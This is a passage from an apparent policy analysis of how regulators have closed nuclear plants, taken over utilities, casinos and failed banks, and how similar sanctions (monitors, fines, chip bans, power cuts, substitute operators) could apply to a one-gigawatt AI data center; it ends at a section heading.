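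The tests came on top of ordinary maintenance, and about 20 of France's 58 reactors were offline in early November. Electricity for delivery the next day averaged about €65 per megawatt-hour that month, compared with about €37 over the whole year. For one hour on the evening of November 7 it cost €874. France normally sells a lot of power to its neighbors, but its net exports fell from about 62 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 39 in 2016, and for part of the winter it was a net importer. Gas and coal plants ran much more. The grid operator, RTE, warned that in a severe cold spell it might have to cut off large factories, lower the voltage and, as a last resort, black out neighborhoods in turn, though it never needed the blackouts.

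ASN began allowing restarts in December, on condition that EDF limited how quickly it heated and cooled the affected parts. The American official quoted earlier had said that closing half the US fleet for six months could not be done. France had about a third of its fleet offline, and for a shorter time, which did not disprove his claim but did show that a regulator could act on a fault common to many plants. This was possible partly because some reactors were already down for maintenance and each of the others could return as soon as it passed.

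In the second case, ASN ordered a shutdown because of a weak canal embankment rather than a fault in the reactors. The Tricastin plant in southern France sits below the canal, behind the embankment. On August 18, 2017, EDF told ASN that about 400 meters of the embankment might give way in the strongest earthquake the plant was meant to survive. The resulting flood could cause the fuel in all four reactors to melt and keep emergency crews from reaching them, according to ASN's *Insufficient seismic resistance of a part of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment*. According to an ASN technical note, the fuel could melt within hours. On September 27, ASN ordered EDF to shut down the whole plant, about 3,700 MW, as quickly as possible.

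EDF said in a statement quoted by NucNet that it "does not share the view" that the reactors had to be shut down during the repairs, but that it would carry out the decision without delay. It strengthened the embankment, and in December ASN approved the restart of three reactors. The fourth stayed offline for maintenance.

If all four reactors would otherwise have run at full power for those ten weeks, the order prevented them from generating roughly 6 terawatt-hours, a little over 1 percent of France's electricity output for the year. At €55 per megawatt-hour, around the market price that autumn, this electricity was worth about €340 million. EDF saved some fuel but had to replace power it had promised to customers.

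The timing helped ASN, since demand is low in early autumn and EDF finished the repair before the coldest weeks. ASN may also have been more willing to act because the possible accident was so severe. In 2019 it ordered further work on the embankment but let the plant keep running, as World Nuclear News' *EDF ordered to extend work on canal at Tricastin* reported, so it evidently did not treat closure as the automatic response to every weakness in the canal.

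### Germany: an unlawful order and an expensive law

Germany closed its reactors quickly and permanently, without alleging that their owners had broken any rule. In late 2010 the government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the states with reactors announced that the oldest would shut for three months of safety checks. The order covered seven reactors, and an eighth, Krümmel, was already offline and stayed offline. The eight had a combined capacity of about 8,400 MW, though two of them, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had hardly run since 2007.

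In August a new law permanently ended all eight reactors' right to produce electricity and set closing dates for the other nine, the last of them in 2022. Germany still had enough electricity. It had been exporting more power than it imported, and its net exports fell from about 18 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 6 in 2011. Renewable output was also growing, and the network regulator kept some fossil fuel plants in reserve for the winter. Coal plants replaced some of the lost nuclear power, which added to air pollution.

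German states supervise nuclear plants under the direction of the federal environment ministry. The utility RWE challenged Hesse's order to shut down the company's two reactors at Biblis. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because Hesse had not given RWE a hearing and had not properly established a violation or a danger, one of which was required to stop a plant temporarily. The earthquake in Japan may have been a good reason to review German reactors, but it was not evidence of a defect at Biblis. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December.

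RWE sued for €235 million in damages. Two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, brought similar claims worth about €640 million, but lower courts rejected them, largely because the companies had not contested the orders at the time. The utilities seem to have dropped these claims as part of a wider deal on who would pay for nuclear waste. If so, the government paid very little in damages for the unlawful orders, though it spent years in court over them.

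The much larger bill came from the August law, which was mostly lawful. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court held that parliament could end nuclear power without paying for the reactors themselves. It required compensation in two narrower situations. An earlier law had allotted each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce, and some companies could no longer use all of theirs. Others had invested in their plants between the 2010 extension and its reversal. Parliament's first attempt at a compensation scheme failed in the same court in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.43 billion:

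| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

About €2.29 billion of this was for the unused electricity allotments and €142.5 million for wasted investments. In return, the companies ended their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case in which the Swedish state company Vattenfall sought several billion euros.

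A regulator that skips the hearing or cites the wrong power can lose in court even if it had good reasons for the closure. Most of the money, though, compensated the companies for a policy change that upset their rights under earlier laws. A data center operator that had trained a forbidden model would have a much weaker claim, because it would have lost its license through its own conduct. But if a government closed licensed sites because it had come to fear AI in general, it might owe their owners a great deal. This would depend on national law, and American courts do not apply the German rules.

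The amount Germany paid should also worry a regulator that wants to avoid paying compensation for a policy change by claiming that the operator committed a violation. Courts would check whether there had been a violation, as they did in the Biblis case.

### What made the closures possible

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why officials were able to act:

| Case | Capacity | Running before? | Time stopped | Way back | Who decided |
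|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamaoka, 2011 | 3,600 MW | Partly | Over 15 years so far | New defenses, later a full safety review | Prime minister, by request |
| Sendai, 2020 | 1,800 MW | Yes | 7 to 8 months | Finish the required facility | Independent regulator |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 | 8,200 MW | No | 32 months | Pass security inspections | Independent regulator |
| Tsuruga 2, 2024 | 1,200 MW | No | No end date | New application | Independent regulator |
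| French steel tests, 2016 | 5,000 MW (last five reactors) | Yes | Weeks to months | Pass the tests | Independent regulator |
| Tricastin, 2017 | 3,700 MW | Yes | About 10 weeks | Repair the embankment | Independent regulator |
| Germany, 2011 | 8,400 MW | Mostly | Permanent | None after August 2011 | Federal and state governments |

Spare capacity was the only condition present in every case. Japan could run its fossil fuel plants harder, France had gas plants and could buy power from its neighbors, and Germany had surplus power. Tricastin's output was about 4 percent of France's highest demand that year, so other plants could replace it at a higher cost. No authority in these cases closed a plant knowing that blackouts would follow. Spare capacity meant that closures led to higher bills rather than a possible loss of service, which made the collateral harm much smaller. A threat to close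 a plant is therefore more credible when the grid has spare capacity.

Spare capacity is easier to use for electricity than for computing, because the grid can switch between plants almost instantly and a household cannot tell which one its power comes from.

In most of the closures, the regulator could point to a specific defect, which helped justify the closure, and the owner knew what to fix. Even if EDF disagreed with ASN about Tricastin, it could see that repairing 400 meters of embankment would take weeks, which was probably quicker than a lawsuit. TEPCO also had a stated condition to meet. The German government could not point to a specific defect and, after August, gave the plants no way to return, and it faced ten years of litigation. But the German closures also lasted longest and affected the most running capacity, so the owners had more to sue over in any case.

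The importance of an independent regulator is harder to judge. Politicians stopped the German reactors and Hamaoka in 2011, so independence is clearly not necessary when the public is frightened and elected leaders want a closure. It probably matters more when leaders do not want one. ASN stopped reactors that belonged mostly to the French state, and the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2 while the government was trying to restart as many reactors as possible. Both decisions would have been harder for an agency inside the energy ministry.

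There are too few cases to tell which of the four conditions mattered most. The independent regulators nearly always had a specific defect to point to, a way for the plant to reopen, and enough electricity from elsewhere. The accident at Fukushima also made officials and voters in all three countries more afraid of nuclear power.

The comparison also leaves out closures that officials considered but didn't carry out. The dropped order to shut down Davis-Besse became a scandal because workers later found a hole in the reactor's lid. If French or Japanese officials have dropped similar orders and nothing went wrong afterward, the public may never have heard about it.

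## Replacing the operator while the service continues: Pacific Gas and Electric, Crown Melbourne and failed banks

When authorities acted against reactors in Japan, France and Germany, the plants stopped producing power or stayed off. Authorities can also take a facility away from the company that runs it and leave the facility running. The owner loses control of a valuable business, while its customers keep their service. In the compliance condition given earlier, the operator's loss (L) stays large, but the chance that the regulator acts (q) should rise because acting would do much less collateral harm.

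A regulator can penalize a company by giving its business to a new operator while the service continues. California has prepared a penalty like this for Pacific Gas and Electric, its largest utility, and the Australian state of Victoria prepared one for the casino Crown Melbourne, but neither company has lost its business. Bank regulators regularly use one on banks that run out of money.

### How California came to threaten PG&E

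Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016. The court fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for five years. PG&E was still on probation in August 2021, when a federal judge ordered it to explain its part in another fire (Wildfire Today, 2021).

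In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 buildings. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million. Claims from this and other fires had already driven it into bankruptcy. It agreed to pay $25.5 billion to settle them, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution SED-8* (2024).

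The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's private utilities. It had unusual leverage in 2020 because PG&E needed its approval to leave bankruptcy. The commission approved the company's plan that May on several conditions, including a new six-step enforcement process that could end with PG&E losing its certificate of public convenience and necessity, its license to operate as a utility.

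### The six steps

The CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out the steps and what triggers them. In simplified form:

| Step | Main triggers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced reporting | PG&E has no approved wildfire plan, or makes too little progress on safety targets | PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem, and CPUC staff monitor it |
| 2. Oversight of management | PG&E fails to carry out its step 1 plan, does not report a systemic safety problem, misses reliability standards, or has an accident that destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings and appears to result from rule-breaking or imprudent management | More inspections, and quarterly appearances before the CPUC |
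| 3. Independent monitor | PG&E fails to carry out its step 2 plan, or has no state safety certificate | An outside monitor oversees and certifies a new plan |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | PG&E fails to carry out its step 3 plan, goes three years without a safety certificate, or endangers the public through gross negligence or repeated violations | An executive from an independent list takes charge of the repairs |
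| 5. Receiver | PG&E fails to carry out its step 4 plan | The CPUC asks a court to put a receiver in control of the company |
| 6. Review of the license | The receiver decides, after at least nine months, that it cannot restore safe service; or 18 months pass without a solution; or no receiver is available | The CPUC may add conditions to the license or revoke it |

The CPUC would normally take the steps in order, but certain events allow it to start at a higher one. For example, it goes to step 4 if it formally finds that willful misconduct or repeated serious violations caused an accident that destroyed 1,000 buildings.

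At step 5, PG&E's directors would lose control to a receiver, before the CPUC began to review the license. A receiver is someone a court appoints to run a business in place of its managers. The same crews would keep repairing the lines, and customers would keep paying their bills. The people responsible for the failures would usually have lost control months before the CPUC considered revocation. This makes the threat to remove them much easier to carry out than the threat to revoke the company's license.

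The receiver could not sell PG&E's assets or shares, however, so it could not hand the business to a permanent successor. Before the CPUC adopted the process, San Francisco complained that the commission might take years to reach revocation and still not have investigated who should supply gas and electricity afterward, according to the CPUC's 2020 decision. The adopted process has no step for choosing a successor. California's legislature partly addressed this in June 2020 with the Golden State Energy Act, which allows the governor to set up a nonprofit corporation to take over PG&E's business.

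The CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, wanted the license review to come before the receiver. The receiver could then stay until the companies replacing PG&E were set up. That order makes more sense if the aim is to replace PG&E. The commission openly preferred to repair the company, and its own order makes more sense for that. It hoped never to reach the last step and called revoking the license of a company of PG&E's size "a large and complex task".

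PG&E accepted that the CPUC could revoke its license but asked for at least 12 months between the upper steps of the enforcement process. It argued that investors would otherwise fear a rapid escalation and charge more to lend to it. The commission did not grant the request, answering that a defined series of steps gave investors more certainty than having none, and that PG&E faced extra scrutiny only because its safety record was "abysmal". PG&E's objection still has some force, because customers eventually pay much of a utility's borrowing costs and so may pay more even if the license is never revoked.

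The CPUC cited its revocation of the licenses of 43 telephone companies in 2010 and 106 more in 2012 as evidence that it was willing to revoke licenses. This is weak evidence that it would revoke PG&E's, because a household in Fresno has only one set of power lines, whereas a telephone customer can usually switch to another company.

### How far up the steps PG&E has gone

On April 15, 2021, the CPUC placed PG&E on step 1 because the company had not focused its tree clearing on its riskiest power lines. The CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) explains that less than 5 percent of the extra clearing PG&E did in 2020 was on its 20 riskiest lines. PG&E had aimed to do half the work on the riskier half of its lines, which is the share it could have expected from choosing lines at random.

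PG&E changed its goal, and in 2021, 98 percent of its clearing work was in the riskiest fifth of its line segments. The CPUC released it from step 1 on December 1, 2022. Step 1 seems to have worked, although commission staff noted that PG&E had not compared the modeled fire risk before and after the clearing. The correction also cost PG&E fairly little, since it mainly had to send crews to different places.

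In August 2021 the CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, ordered staff to examine whether PG&E should move to a higher step, after the company reported that it had missed inspections of substations, poles and transmission lines. Batjer (2021) told PG&E's chief executive that the commission had already had to remind the company of its safety duties too many times, but PG&E stayed on step 1.

That July, a tree had fallen against a PG&E line in a remote canyon, and the line stayed live for about ten hours. The resulting Dixie Fire burned nearly a million acres and destroyed about 1,300 buildings. Only homes and commercial buildings count toward step 2's threshold of 1,000. California's fire agency listed 783 residential buildings, 148 commercial buildings and 466 detached structures. The count is 931 without the detached structures and 1,397 with them. (The second figure is higher than the reported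 total, perhaps because it includes damaged buildings.) Whether the fire met the threshold seems to depend on whether structures such as garages and sheds count as dwellings.

The CPUC does not appear to have resolved the question publicly. In 2023 its enforcement staff negotiated a $45 million settlement with PG&E over the fire. The Public Advocates Office argued that step 2 required only the appearance of a violation, so the commission did not have to prove one. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma asked for a thorough assessment of whether the fire triggered step 2. The staff and PG&E replied that this was outside the settlement's scope. The commission approved the settlement in January 2024, with Shiroma and Commissioner Darcie Houck voting against it, as The Spokesman-Review reported.

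The Dixie settlement was mild by the CPUC's standards. PG&E had agreed to pay $125 million over the 2019 Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings, or about $334,000 per building. The Dixie settlement came to about $34,000 per building, and most of it paid for PG&E to move its inspection records from paper to computers. CPUC staff said the facts were disputed and they had weighed the risk of losing a full case, which may explain some of the difference.

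The CPUC's page on the process, *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*, lists no placement since PG&E's release in 2022. Poor reliability can also lead to step 2. According to the CPUC (2026), San Francisco asked in March 2026 for an investigation into the city's power outages in December 2025, but PG&E responded that CPUC staff were already reviewing the main failure.

So nobody has tested steps 2 to 6. PG&E is not known to have started a fire as destructive as Dixie since then, so the lack of later placements could mean that it has become safer. But the commission's handling of Dixie gives PG&E little reason to expect rapid escalation. PG&E also moves up only if the CPUC passes a resolution, so it stays where it is if the commissioners disagree or would rather not decide.

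### Crown Melbourne and a license that would end by default

Victoria wrote the opposite rule for Crown Melbourne, which has the exclusive right to run a casino in the city. In 2021 a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry) led by Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, found that Crown had allowed money laundering, exploited people with gambling problems and misled its regulator. It concluded that Crown was unfit to hold its license.

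He nevertheless advised the government not to cancel the license immediately. Crown was one of the state's largest employers, with more than 11,000 people working at the site, and closing it would have hurt many innocent people. InterGame's *VGCCC gives Crown Melbourne green light* reports that he also thought the company had the will and ability to reform, and he recommended two years of strict independent oversight.

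Jobs and tourism were enough reason to give Crown two years' grace, even though nobody's safety depends on a casino and gamblers have other forms of entertainment. This suggests that officials may hesitate to close a facility even when it isn't essential.

The government appointed a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, with the power to control the company. He could attend board meetings, inspect any record, give directions and veto the board's decisions, but Crown's executives still ran the casino day to day. The state also created a new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), and raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million, according to the VGCCC's *Crown Casino*.

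Under the old limit, Crown could have treated fines as a minor expense. The VGCCC soon used the higher limit, fining Crown A$80 million in May 2022 for disguising gamblers' payments from China as hotel charges. GGRAsia (2024) reports that the VGCCC announced another A$120 million in fines in November 2022.

The casino also changed owners during these two years, when Blackstone, an American investment firm, bought Crown's parent company for A$8.9 billion in June 2022. The sale replaced the people at the top without interrupting service, much as a forced sale would have, but the old shareholders got a good price. James Packer, the largest of them, received about A$3.3 billion. An owner who expects to be able to sell on those terms has less reason to fear losing a license. Blackstone bore the fines imposed after the sale, which it had presumably allowed for in its offer.

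Parliament's most unusual measure was to have the license canceled automatically at the end of the two years unless the VGCCC decided that it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown had become suitable to run the casino and that keeping the license in force was in the public interest. Crown would have lost its license if the VGCCC had done nothing or had been unable to decide, so the company had a strong reason to supply evidence quickly.

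The growth cap on Wells Fargo also stayed in place until officials acted, but the bank could continue most of its business in the meantime, whereas Crown would have lost its main business.

The VGCCC decided on March 13, 2024, in its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), that Crown could keep its Melbourne casino, and announced this two weeks later. The special manager had found that Crown had fixed the systemic failings the inquiry identified, and the VGCCC called his final report "instrumental" in its decision. Crown then regained full control, as Vixio's *Victoria Regulator Rules Crown Resorts Can Keep Melbourne Casino* (2024) reported. The regulator's chair, Fran Thorn, still described the casino's history as "a tale of extraordinary abuse of privilege" in *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024).

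Reversing the default changes which decision is awkward for a regulator, but it does not reduce the harm of closure. To revoke a license, officials ordinarily have to sign an order that puts thousands of people out of work. In Victoria, they instead had to sign a finding that a disgraced company had reformed, and they would look foolish if another scandal followed. A regulator might still prefer to risk a scandal that might never happen, because the job losses would be certain and immediate.

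The wording of the law limited this somewhat. Crown had to pass both tests, so the VGCCC could not lawfully let an unfit company keep its license, even if the public interest favored keeping the casino open. But officials who fear the consequences of one finding may more readily believe the opposite, as probably happened when the NRC's staff decided that Davis-Besse could safely wait. The special manager had a similar problem, because he had spent two years supervising Crown's reforms and a finding that it was still unfit would have been partly a judgment on his own work.

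There are good reasons to think the approval was sincere. Crown had a new owner and had paid heavy fines. The VGCCC, which was created because of the scandal, had a political interest in looking tough, and it published its reasons. But the case doesn't show whether the VGCCC would have let the license lapse if Crown had plainly failed to reform. An operator in that position could also ask parliament to extend the deadline.

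### Silicon Valley Bank, closed on Friday and open on Monday

Bank regulators have far more practice at removing an operator. Large banks in the United States and many other countries must prepare resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how the authorities could close or sell the bank while its essential services continue. Governments widely adopted this requirement after the 2008 financial crisis, when many had rescued big banks because they had no other way to keep payments and deposits working.

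A common tool is a bridge bank. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, becomes the failed bank's receiver. It can set up a temporary new bank, move the deposits and most of the business into it, and run it until it finds a buyer. The shareholders' claims stay with the failed bank and are usually worth nothing.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and served a large share of American technology startups. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they took out $42 billion. California's bank regulator closed SVB the next morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

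The FDIC abandoned its first approach after two days. On Friday it announced that insured customers would have their money by Monday, while uninsured customers would get part of theirs within a week and learn about the rest later. Over the weekend, officials worried that many startups would be unable to pay their staff and that depositors would flee other banks. On Sunday the government announced that it would protect every deposit at the bank. The FDIC opened a bridge bank on Monday with a new chief executive, and on March 26 First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy most of it.

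The change of operator went well. The old managers lost their jobs and the shareholders lost their investment, but customers could use their accounts on the next business day. The FDIC had closed more than 500 banks since 2008, so its staff knew how to take over a bank in a weekend.

The smooth result was expensive, though, and required an exception to the usual rules. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* explains that the FDIC could cover the uninsured deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, only because the authorities invoked a "systemic risk exception" that lifted the normal limits on FDIC spending. The FDIC first estimated the cost of SVB's failure at about $20 billion and later charged other banks for protecting the uninsured deposits.

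SVB had filed its first resolution plan only three months before it failed. Regulators had not treated it as a bank whose collapse could threaten the whole system, and by using the exception they in effect admitted that they had been wrong. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies, also noted that banks outside the official list of globally important ones "can still be systemic". Similarly, a government may not discover which facilities the public depends on until one closes.

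### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

A week after SVB failed, Switzerland had to decide what to do with Credit Suisse, a much larger bank on the FSB's list of globally important banks. Credit Suisse had been losing customers for months after a series of scandals and losses. Unlike SVB, it had a resolution plan that the authorities had worked on for years. Under that plan, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, would have canceled the shares and turned tens of billions of francs of bonds into new shares. The bondholders would then have owned a bank with fresh capital, which could have stayed open while new managers reorganized it.

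On Sunday, March 19, the authorities instead arranged for UBS, the other big Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government promised to bear up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in emergency loans, and the government guaranteed half of that amount. Credit Suisse's shareholders received something for their shares, whereas under the plan they would have received nothing.

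Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter later said that she had little choice, because the economic consequences might have been severe. She was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan report notes* (2023). Her reluctance was understandable, because markets were already frightened by the American failures, she had a weekend to decide, and UBS was available as a buyer. Nobody had tried the plan's method on a bank of that size, and if it had gone wrong, Switzerland might have started a worldwide banking crisis.

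The FSB reviewed the decision that October and disagreed that the plan was unusable. It concluded that the international rules on closing banks had given the Swiss "an executable alternative to the solution that they deemed preferable". The FSB wrote the standards behind those rules, so it was partly reviewing its own work. It also found problems to fix, and in December the FSB (2023) said it would examine whether governments had enough emergency funding available for the range of ways a bank might fail.

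In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry into the last years of Credit Suisse published a unanimous report that blamed the bank's management for the crisis, according to bluewin's *Parliamentary commission calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger*. The inquiry found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis and that they had prevented a global one (Swiss Parliament, 2024). But it also found that the law on large banks focused too heavily on Switzerland, especially in its emergency planning, in a passage quoted by niepelt.ch. Credit Suisse had major operations in New York and London, so an emergency plan for the bank had to account for what would happen there.

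These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The FSB mainly considered whether Switzerland could have carried out the plan, and it seems that it could have. The inquiry considered whether the authorities had acted reasonably. Nobody can know whether using the plan would have set off a panic, but its effects abroad were so uncertain that it was reasonable to distrust it.

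The plan did little to make the threat credible. It was meant to convince bankers and investors that the state could let a giant bank fail, but the official who had to approve it did not trust it when it was needed. American officials behaved somewhat similarly with SVB. They closed the bank but dropped the part of their usual procedure that would have imposed losses on large depositors. In both countries, officials followed the prepared method only as far as they thought the public would stay calm.

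Practice probably explains much of the difference in trust. The FDIC had taken over hundreds of smaller banks, while no country had used the Swiss method on a global bank. An agency preparing to replace the operator of a very large facility could rehearse the first days or try the procedure on a smaller licensee first. A rehearsal would not reproduce the panic of a real crisis, but it might show whether the passwords work and the contracts allow a transfer.

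### What a replacement operator needs

A regulator first needs the legal power to take control before the old operator has finished contesting the decision. American bank regulators can seize a failing bank without a prior hearing, and its owners then have 30 days to challenge the seizure in court. The process for PG&E is weaker, because a court must approve a receiver and the CPUC can ask for one only as far as California law allows at the time.

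A government that writes rules during a crisis may have to argue about them for years. Switzerland had to create some of the legal authority for the Credit Suisse takeover by emergency decree. The parliamentary inquiry considered this use of emergency law legal. But FINMA also wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds that weekend, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that it had lacked a proper legal basis for doing so. FINMA appealed.

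Failed banks are also easier to seize because they have usually run out of money. Their owners have little left to protect, and customers welcome the rescue. But a company that has broken its license conditions may be highly profitable, as Crown was for years, so its owners can afford good lawyers and would have a strong claim to compensation for their property.

A new operator also needs the old operator's staff. PG&E had about 25,000 employees in 2020, and nobody could have hired and trained replacements for them all. The FDIC offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay so that enough of them would stay. In all of these cases, the authorities planned to replace a few people at the top and keep nearly everyone else. This works if senior managers caused the problem, but less well if the engineers helped to hide the violation or if a few indispensable specialists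 would rather leave with their old employer. Losing such specialists could be a serious problem for a substitute operator at a data center.

A replacement operator needs money from the first day, even if the business is sound, because suppliers may demand cash from a manager they do not know and customers may leave. The FDIC could draw on an insurance fund that banks had paid into for years. A receiver at PG&E would have the income from customers' bills but might also face claims from the next fire.

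Finally, the facility needs a long-term owner. Private buyers tend to want a bargain or only the best parts of a business. First Citizens emerged as SVB's buyer after 16 days and got about $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion. In 2019, San Francisco offered $2.5 billion for PG&E's power lines in the city, where wildfires are rare, but nobody was bidding for the lines through the forests. PG&E turned the offer down. A public body can take what private buyers don't want, as the nonprofit in California's 2020 law might, but the nonprofit would need a great deal of money to pay PG&E's owners.

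A large buyer may also be available only once. The Swiss authorities resolved Credit Suisse's crisis in 2023 by letting UBS absorb it, but UBS is now the country's only global bank. If it fails, no other Swiss bank will be large enough to buy it.

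## Sanctions for a one-gigawatt data center, from fines to closure

Regulators could apply most of the penalties used in banking, nuclear power and other industries to a large data center, though some would work better than others. Suppose one company owns a one-gigawatt site that brings in $10 billion a year. Two-fifths of its chips train the company's own models and earn nothing directly. Another two-fifths serve finished models to users for $7 billion, and cloud customers rent the remaining fifth for $3 billion. The split is invented, but the total is in line with ordinary rental prices.

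The site takes in about $27 million a day ($10 billion ÷ 365). It costs about $23 million a day, based on Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site. Most of that cost continues if the machines stop. Inspectors have found that the company trained a model above the legal limit without reporting it. The table lists the main sanctions from mildest to harshest, with rough figures for this site.

| Sanction | Cost to the company | Collateral harm | Reversible? | How to check compliance | How it could fail |
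|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | About $25 million a year | None | Yes | Monitor reports to the regulator | Monitor misses things or becomes too friendly |
| Fines | Up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act | Little | Yes, by refund | Payment | Paying is cheaper than obeying |
| Ban on adding chips | $0.4 to $1.6 billion a year for one canceled 250 MW building | Less capacity for future customers | Yes | Count chips against the register | Company grows elsewhere |
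| Halt to large training runs | Delay to its next model | Little | Yes, except for lost time | Logs, inspectors and limits on cabling | Training disguised as serving |
| 40 percent power cut | From almost nothing to $6.5 billion a year | Depends on which work the company drops | Yes, within hours or days | Electricity meters | Backup generators |
| Substitute operator | Control of the site | Low if the staff stay | Only until a sale | Court and regulator supervise | Staff leave, or nobody wants to buy |
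| Refusal to renew | Similar to closure, but later | Customers have time to leave | Until the license expires | Expiry date | Renewal application keeps the license alive |
| Closure after customers move | About $11 billion | $1.5 to $2.2 billion or more | Hardly | Meters and empty racks | Officials give in during the notice period |

### Monitors and fines

A monitor is a sensible first step because the regulator needs people on site to check compliance with everything else. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, less than one day's revenue. They could read the logs of computing jobs, interview engineers and compare the chips in the racks with the official register.

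Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of overseeing AI chips by how close they are to working. He considers physical inspection usable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. A resident team would come closer to continuous coverage, but it might grow sympathetic to the company or start to see the company's reform as its own achievement, as could have happened to the special manager at Crown. The regulator could rotate the team and pay it out of license fees, so that the company neither chose the monitors nor paid them directly.

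Fines do little harm to anyone but the operator, and a court can order a refund if the regulator was wrong. But they can be too small to deter a large company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns local governments in *Establish Strong Enforcement Mechanisms for Violations* that "nominal fines for violations mean nothing to hyperscale data centers". The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day is about 7 percent of the example site's daily revenue, while its $20 million maximum for violating the emergency provisions is 73 percent.

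Even the higher fine might not persuade the company to shut the whole site. If it shut down, it would lose $27 million a day in revenue and save only about $1.6 million in electricity. If it kept running and paid the fine of $20 million a day, it would be nearly $6 million a day better off. The comparison uses revenue rather than profit because the company would bear most of its costs either way.

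Lieu and Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Homeland Security refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for an order. Executives who ignored the order would risk punishment for contempt, which many of them would probably fear more than a fine on the company.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, the maximum is 7 percent or €35 million, again whichever is higher. If the example site were the company's only business, a 3 percent fine would be $300 million, or 11 days of revenue. A company with $100 billion in turnover could owe $3 billion for the same violation, or almost four months of the site's revenue.

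A fine set as a percentage grows with the company, while Congress would have to amend a dollar limit to keep up. But a single fine does not grow if the company delays complying. A licensing law could instead set a daily fine that doubled each week. Starting at $1 million a day, it would reach $32 million a day in the sixth week, more than the site takes in daily. The first five weeks would cost the company $217 million in total, giving it time to comply while the fines were still relatively low.

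Fines on this scale would not reliably stop a company that expected a forbidden model to be worth $6 billion. Even a fine of $20 million a day would total only $1.2 billion over a two-month training run.

### A ban on adding chips

A regulator could fairly easily adapt the growth cap on Wells Fargo into a ban on adding computing power. Existing customers would keep their service, and inspectors would only have to count the chips, without knowing what they were computing.

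If the ban stopped the company from opening a new 250 MW building, the company would lose $0.4 to $1.6 billion in yearly profit. At ordinary rental prices, the building would have brought in $2.5 to $3.8 billion a year and cost about $2.1 billion a year. The loss would be larger if the company had planned several more buildings.

The ban would also get harsher as the hardware aged. Assuming new chips do 40 percent more computing per dollar each year, a rival buying chips three years from now would get 2.7 times as much computing for its money as it would today. The company under the ban would have to match that rival's prices with older machines. If the ban also covered replacements and chips lasted five years, the site would lose about a fifth of its capacity each year until it closed, a much faster decline than the 7 percent yearly cuts that the OCC can impose on TD Bank.

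A regulator that wanted only to stop growth would have to let the company replace its chips, but a limit on the number of chips would still let computing power grow. If each year's new chips did 40 percent more work than the previous year's, and the company replaced a fifth of its chips every year, the site's computing power would triple in five years. A limit on total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, would avoid this.

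Officials seem to find it fairly easy to delay growth. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection, partly because some had not complied with a survey of their water and power use. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed the next phase of its connection studies, due to start four days later. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes these events and notes that the audit did not itself change any policy. The delay affected every developer in the queue, including those that had answered the survey.

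The company could try to grow elsewhere by renting chips from a competitor or building abroad. The ban should therefore cover all the computing power the company owns or rents in any country, unlike TD's cap, and complying with it should be a condition of keeping the company's American license. Inspectors might have trouble checking a foreign site, but the company would risk its domestic business if a whistleblower reported a violation there.

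A company might also threaten to leave the country. It could take its chips if export rules allowed, but it would leave behind the buildings, cooling equipment and grid connection, which are roughly a third of the $40 to $50 billion price. It would also need another gigawatt of power. The threat is therefore more believable for its next site than for the existing one. Cloud customers can leave more easily because, as Ansari observes, they can switch to providers in countries with looser rules. A national license cannot prevent that, but an agreement among the main countries could. Until there is one, export controls on chips limit how much computing power countries with looser rules can offer.

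### Halting large training runs

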